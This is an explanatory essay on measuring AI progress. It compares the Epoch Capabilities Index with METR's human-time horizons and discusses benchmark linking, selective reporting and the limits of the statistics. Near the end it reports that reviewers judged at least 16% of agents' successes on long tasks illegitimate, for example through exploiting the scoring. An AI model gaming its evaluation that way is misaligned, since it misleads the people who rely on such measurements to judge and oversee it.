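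Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that capability had risen in a roughly straight line over the years. The method uses no information about dates, so nothing in the formula forces the line to be straight, and an upward bend would be evidence that progress had sped up.

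The index's points have no meaning in themselves. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could do, as measured by METR. If that still held, Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would amount to 4.8 doublings, meaning it could handle tasks about 28 times as long. But the rule of thumb comes from much weaker models.

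Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can change the index value of a model whose own scores haven't changed. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Anyone tracking progress should therefore take all values from the same edition of the index. Epoch AI now publishes a range of plausible values with each score, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the current method as a better basis for those ranges.

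A more fundamental criticism is that one number can't describe models with different strengths. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 and had a record 170 in mathematics. But in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. A company that used the general index to choose a model for writing code would have chosen the wrong one.

The problem gets worse when people are placed on the same scale as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so a single axis would have to rate them as both easy and difficult. The post proposes four separate abilities instead, which describes the models better but gives up the single trend line that makes the index attractive.

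Poor data is another weakness. Developers choose which scores to report and may tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself to limit selective reporting, but concedes that tuning can still inflate the index. It suspects that models with downloadable weights are tuned more aggressively, in which case they are further behind the leading closed models than the index shows. In its summary of the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI calls the method "just an early attempt" and asks for scores that are easier to compare directly.

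### Human working time as a common scale

The ECI estimates how difficult a benchmark is from the models' own results. METR measures difficulty directly, by how long skilled people need for a task. It then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the same kind of formula, with the logarithm of the human time t as the difficulty. The model's ability is the logarithm of its "time horizon" h, the length of task it completes half the time. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

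Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a May 2026 METR report on the best public models of that February and March. Their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was about 12 hours, but they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Twelve hours is three doublings of 1.5, so a logistic curve through both points has a slope of (ln 4)/3 ≈ 0.46 per doubling. On this curve, a model would succeed at 93% of 15-minute tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks. Task length is the time a person would need, and a model may finish much faster.

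The main advantage of hours is that they mean the same thing on every test. METR can add a harder task as soon as people have done it, without rerunning old models to link the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models back to 2019, when they could do only very short tasks.

The scale still depends on the tasks used. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results. Over the whole period, the time horizon doubled every 196 days with the old tasks and every 197 with the new ones. For models since 2023, it doubled every 165 days with the old tasks and every 131 with the new ones. That raises estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, although the models were the same. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, but extending both trends for three years would give horizons that differ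 by a factor of more than three.

METR is also running out of tasks that the best models fail. The plausible range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 61 hours, because few tasks were long enough to show where success drops below half. This makes the estimates depend more on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work.

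Some successes are also false. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the agent had exploited the scoring. Removing 16% of successes would lower a 50% success rate to 42%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI models need for AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

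Rapid progress is still one of the safer conclusions from these records, because the ECI and the time horizon rely on different kinds of difficulty and both have risen strongly. Their exact growth rates are much less certain, especially for the newest models, which have the fewest unsaturated tests.

### The limit of linking

Linking two tests makes their scores comparable, but doesn't make either test more like real work. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) uses SPEC scores to follow two decades of computer speed, and cautions that benchmark results inform a customer only if the suite is close enough to the customer's own workload. Likewise, however many AI benchmarks an index joins, it can't measure how well a model copes with a client who changes the brief halfway through if none of the benchmarks includes that situation.

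Linking tests can also preserve a misleading trend. If a statistician joined Europe's two laboratory fuel tests by multiplying every NEDC value by 1.21, the ratio for cars with values on both, the average for new cars would still fall by 30%, from 206 g/km in 2001 to 144 in 2017. Emissions on the road fell by only about 10%.

Testing cars from both years on the WLTP might have revealed some of the difference, because the newer cars would probably have needed a larger factor than the older ones. But technicians switch off the air conditioning in both tests, so no factor linking the two tests can account for the fuel it uses.
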